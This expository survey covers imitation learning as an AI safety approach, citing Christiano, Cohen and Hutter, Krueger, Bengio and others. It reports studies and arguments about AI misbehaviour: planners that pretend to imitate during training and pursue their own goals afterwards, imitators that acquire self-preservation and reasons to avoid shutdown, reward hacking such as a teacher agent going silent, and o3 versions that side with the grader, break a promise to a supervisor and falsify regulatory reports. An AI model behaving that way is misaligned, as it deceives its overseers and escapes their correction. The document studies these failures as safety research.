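If neither demonstrations nor rankings can determine the objective, a designer might prefer an agent that doesn't pursue one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considers such an agent in *Against mimicry*, a post on the website Arbital. His "copycat" predicts what its user would do in its situation and does it.

A perfect copycat is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". Unlike the boat-racing agent, it has no score to exploit. Christiano argues that copying rules out most disasters in an unusually simple way. The copycat won't plot to take over the world unless its user would do so in the same position.

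Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply the argument to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had. An AI system that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, so training that improves the imitation makes that outcome less likely. Reinforcement learning offers no such protection because it trains for competence rather than resemblance to humans. Cohen and Hutter therefore want regulators to restrict capable long-term planning agents without placing the same burdens on imitation learners.

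Their conclusion is only about extinction. An accurate copy could still lie or blackmail, since people do both. The argument also relies on how people have behaved with ordinary human powers. No recording shows what a person would do with the power to control everyone else, so an imitator that acquired it would have no example to follow.

### When the learner can't match the expert

Christiano's main objection to the copycat is that people and machines have different abilities, so an exact copy is often impossible and the closest one may be useless. Suppose a person trying to stack blocks succeeds 95 percent of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5 percent. If a robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over just as the person does, its closest copy of the person may be to knock them over.

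By many natural measures, the robot that best mimics the person fails every time, even though the designer wants it to stack slowly and succeed. This is because the person sometimes fails but never stacks slowly. KL(learner, expert), for example, is log(1/0.05), or about 3, for a robot that always fails, and infinite for one that ever stacks slowly. A perfectly trained GAIL classifier would identify every slow success as the robot's and give it no reward, but it would give a small reward for a failure.

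In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano finds a related weakness in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm by comparing it with his own scheme. He describes both using three characters. Hugh is the human expert and Arthur is the learner. Eva is a program that looks for a rule to distinguish Hugh's behaviour from Arthur's, as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does when it chooses new weights. Arthur then searches for behaviour that the rule attributes to Hugh. Abbeel and Ng call the rule a reward function, while Christiano prefers to call it a classifier.

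The main difference is that Abbeel and Ng assume Arthur can optimise any weighted sum of the features as well as Hugh can. Christiano gives an example where this assumption fails. A person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which Arthur can't learn to do. Eva's rule becomes "if it collects a star, it's a human". Arthur then trains to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the person's score in other ways.

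Christiano's solution in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* is for Hugh to change his behaviour too. Hugh always completes the task, but in a way that makes Eva mistake him for Arthur. The player would stop collecting stars, and the person with the blocks would stack them slowly. Christiano argues that this is safer than ordinary optimisation because only Hugh chooses actions for their consequences in the world, while Arthur and Eva are just playing a guessing game.

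The scheme can teach Arthur only tasks that he and Hugh can do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur doesn't learn to move at all. Hugh also has to understand Eva's rule well enough to get around it. He might manage this if the rule is a short list of weights, but a large neural network would be much harder to interpret. Christiano proposes the scheme but reports no tests of it.

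### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Another way to deal with an imperfect copy is to let it hand decisions back to the expert. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for environments that never restart, just as a sales representative who offends a client can't start the relationship again. In earlier theory, including the analysis of DAgger, the learner can restart the task as often as necessary.

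The imitator has a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each has a weight, which rises or falls according to how well the model predicts the demonstrator's actions. At every step, the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number chosen by the designer.
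2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives.
3. It picks an action using these lowest probabilities. If they add up to less than 1, it uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to act instead.

In symbols, with m standing for one of the remaining models:

π(a) = minimum over m of m(a)

probability of asking = 1 − sum over all actions of π(a)

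Suppose two models remain when a car reaches a junction. One gives a 70 percent probability of turning left and 30 percent of turning right, while the other gives 20 percent and 80 percent. The imitator turns left with probability 20 percent, turns right with probability 30 percent and asks the demonstrator with probability 50 percent. If either model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own.

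Let w be the starting weight of the model that describes the demonstrator correctly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator keeps this model at every step. While it does, the imitator is no more likely to choose any action by itself than the demonstrator is to choose that action, so it won't do anything by itself that the demonstrator would never do in the same situation.

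An imitator that always asked would satisfy this guarantee too, so they also proved that the questions become rare. If qₜ is the probability of asking at step t and A is the number of available actions, then

average of (q₀³ + q₁³ + q₂³ + …) ≤ A(24/w + 12) / α³

The sum is finite, so the questions must thin out, though they may never stop completely.

The researchers tested the method on an imaginary travel agency with three clients. For each restaurant recommendation, the agent chooses four features, such as whether the restaurant needs a Michelin star. The clients differ in how often they want each feature, which gives 531,441 possible models of the agent. A client leaves when the recommendations clearly don't follow the right pattern. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, about 4 percent of the requests for a recommendation, and no client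 left. With equal starting weights, the formula would have allowed a total of about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so it is little use for predicting how much help the imitator will need in practice.

The guarantee is also much weaker for actions that the demonstrator takes very rarely rather than never. If a bad event has probability p under the demonstrator, the upper bound on its probability under the imitator falls towards zero as p does, but extremely slowly. For very small p, squaring p makes the bound only about eight times smaller.

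All these results require the correct model of the demonstrator to be on the list, which the researchers accept is often unrealistic for a human demonstrator. The designer also has to choose α without knowing w. A smaller α makes the imitator safer, but the imitator then considers more models and queries the demonstrator more often.

### Copying a person who makes plans

Even an imitator that rarely errs can inherit its demonstrators' faults. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that a language model trained to imitate human writing plausibly picks up human drives such as self-preservation, without anyone intending it. They believe that reinforcement learning from human feedback worsens the problem by rewarding answers for their effect on the people judging them. They propose training a system to predict what agents would do without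 becoming an agent itself.

David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, raises a different problem. People make many decisions by planning, so a flexible model that learns to imitate those decisions should learn something like the planning process. It probably won't learn the process exactly, and its version might pursue aims that the person doesn't have. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the model infers a similar process with no time limit. Such a planner might have reasons to acquire resources or avoid shutdown that never affected the person's choices. Krueger is unsure how serious this is, and notes that small errors in the copy may be harmless.

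Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should be clever enough to tell human planning from optimal planning. Even very thorough human work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, looks nothing like seizing control of the world to make sure the paper is perfect. A model that predicted optimal behaviour would therefore fit the recordings badly. They also argue that a model that behaves like a human in most situations and optimally in a few special ones would be a needlessly complicated explanation of the data.

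Cohen and Hutter also answer a version of an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In this version, a network contains a planner that has its own goal. The planner imitates people during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursues its goal afterwards. They reply that, during training, the planner would only approve the output of the part of the network that imitates people. A component that always gives the same answer could do that job, so training should replace the planner or put its parameters to better use. They admit that this reply isn't conclusive and depends partly on the network's design.

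Neither side offers experiments on these questions. Cohen and Hutter's reply to Krueger seems strong where the model has many recordings to fit. In a situation unlike any in the recordings, planning with and without a time limit could fit the data equally well, and no one could tell from the data which one the model had learned.

### Adding a reward to a copy

An imitator's skill is also limited by its demonstrator's. Christiano answers that the demonstrator can use AI assistants, so the next system learns from a person and a machine working together. He suspects this could take performance far beyond human level, but calls it a big open question. He is more concerned that imitating someone is often harder than achieving the same goal in another way.

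Developers have mostly dealt with the limit by training the imitator further on a reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original imitator, as in InstructGPT. The penalty should preserve some of the safety of imitation. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to the original imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the person it imitates.

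Suppose a trusted person would never take a certain action, but a model trained to copy recordings of that person gives the action a probability of 0.5 percent because the recordings don't rule it out. An agent that matches the model exactly also takes the action 0.5 percent of the time, and its KL penalty relative to the model is zero. KL(agent, person) is infinite, however, because the person never takes the action.

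The main proof concerns an idealised copy that considers every possible program as a model of the person and favours short ones. For any such program, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then does whatever earns the most reward. Both fit any recording made before the event equally well. If the second program is Δ bits longer, the copy gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. An agent trained on the reward can therefore wait for the event and then switch to the second program's behaviour, incurring a total penalty of at most about Δ bits. Δ is small when both the event and the reward are simple to describe.

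More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events unrecorded, and the researchers proved that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The researchers looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher, and its reward was another program's rating of how positive the student's replies were. The researchers used KL(agent, original) to limit how far the agent could depart from the original Mixtral over a whole conversation. With the looser of two limits, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used up much of the permitted divergence, but staying silent after that added very little to it.

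The stricter limit still permitted behaviour that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. It made the agent less silent, but GPT-3.5 still rated the original teacher better in 85 percent of comparisons. The experiment showed that an agent allowed to depart only modestly from a copy of human behaviour could adopt behaviour that its human sources would be very unlikely to show. The silence was not a disaster, and the experiment didn't test the claim that the best strategies for a reward are usually simple.

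As a remedy, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest penalising the agent for departing from the imitator that asks for help. As long as its guarantee holds, that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so an agent that stays close to the imitator must be at least as close to the demonstrator. But nobody has a practical way to compute that imitator for a large model, and the agent would sometimes have to ask for help instead of acting. Staying close to human behaviour would also limit how far the agent could surpass people.

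Christiano considers inverse reinforcement learning a sensible fallback when exact mimicry fails, but notes that it reintroduces maximisation and its possible problems. How serious these problems are depends partly on when training stops. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm stops once the learner matches the expert, so Christiano regards it as imitation. An agent trained past that point can exploit the reward inferred from demonstrations, as T-REX's trick in Q*bert and PARED's overlong responses suggest. These results support the concern for small systems and games, but don't show how harmful the same behaviour would be in a more capable agent.

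### Following the grader

Training on a reward may also teach a language model to please the program that scores it, called the grader, instead of doing what its developers intended. The two look identical whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model had learned about the grader:

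1. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite. A second set swapped the two styles.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and checked whose preference each one followed.

If the documents had described only the grader, a helpful model might have assumed that users wanted the same thing. None of the documents described an AI acting on these preferences, so the models had no such behaviour to copy.

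The researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other authorities, the results changed comparatively little during training.

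In another experiment, the documents presented finishing a task and being honest as conflicting goals. In both conditions, they described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool it needed to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
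|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The two columns together suggest that the later model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A developer who saw only the 9 percent would think the model had become more honest. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

On two of the four main programming tests, the increase was smaller and the evidence for it was mixed. All four versions came from a single training run, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. The results support the claim that more training on a reward can make a model follow its grader more. They don't show that imitation alone avoids this, because even the early version had received some reinforcement learning.

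Training by example can also teach unintended lessons. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions. Its answers were misaligned 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

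One explanation is that the model treats its examples as evidence about the kind of author who would write them. The result is evidence that a fault in the demonstrations can affect more than similar tasks. A trustworthy programmer might write insecure code by mistake, and a model trained on that code could behave badly in situations unrelated to programming. This doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter, whose argument concerns accurate copies of ordinary people.
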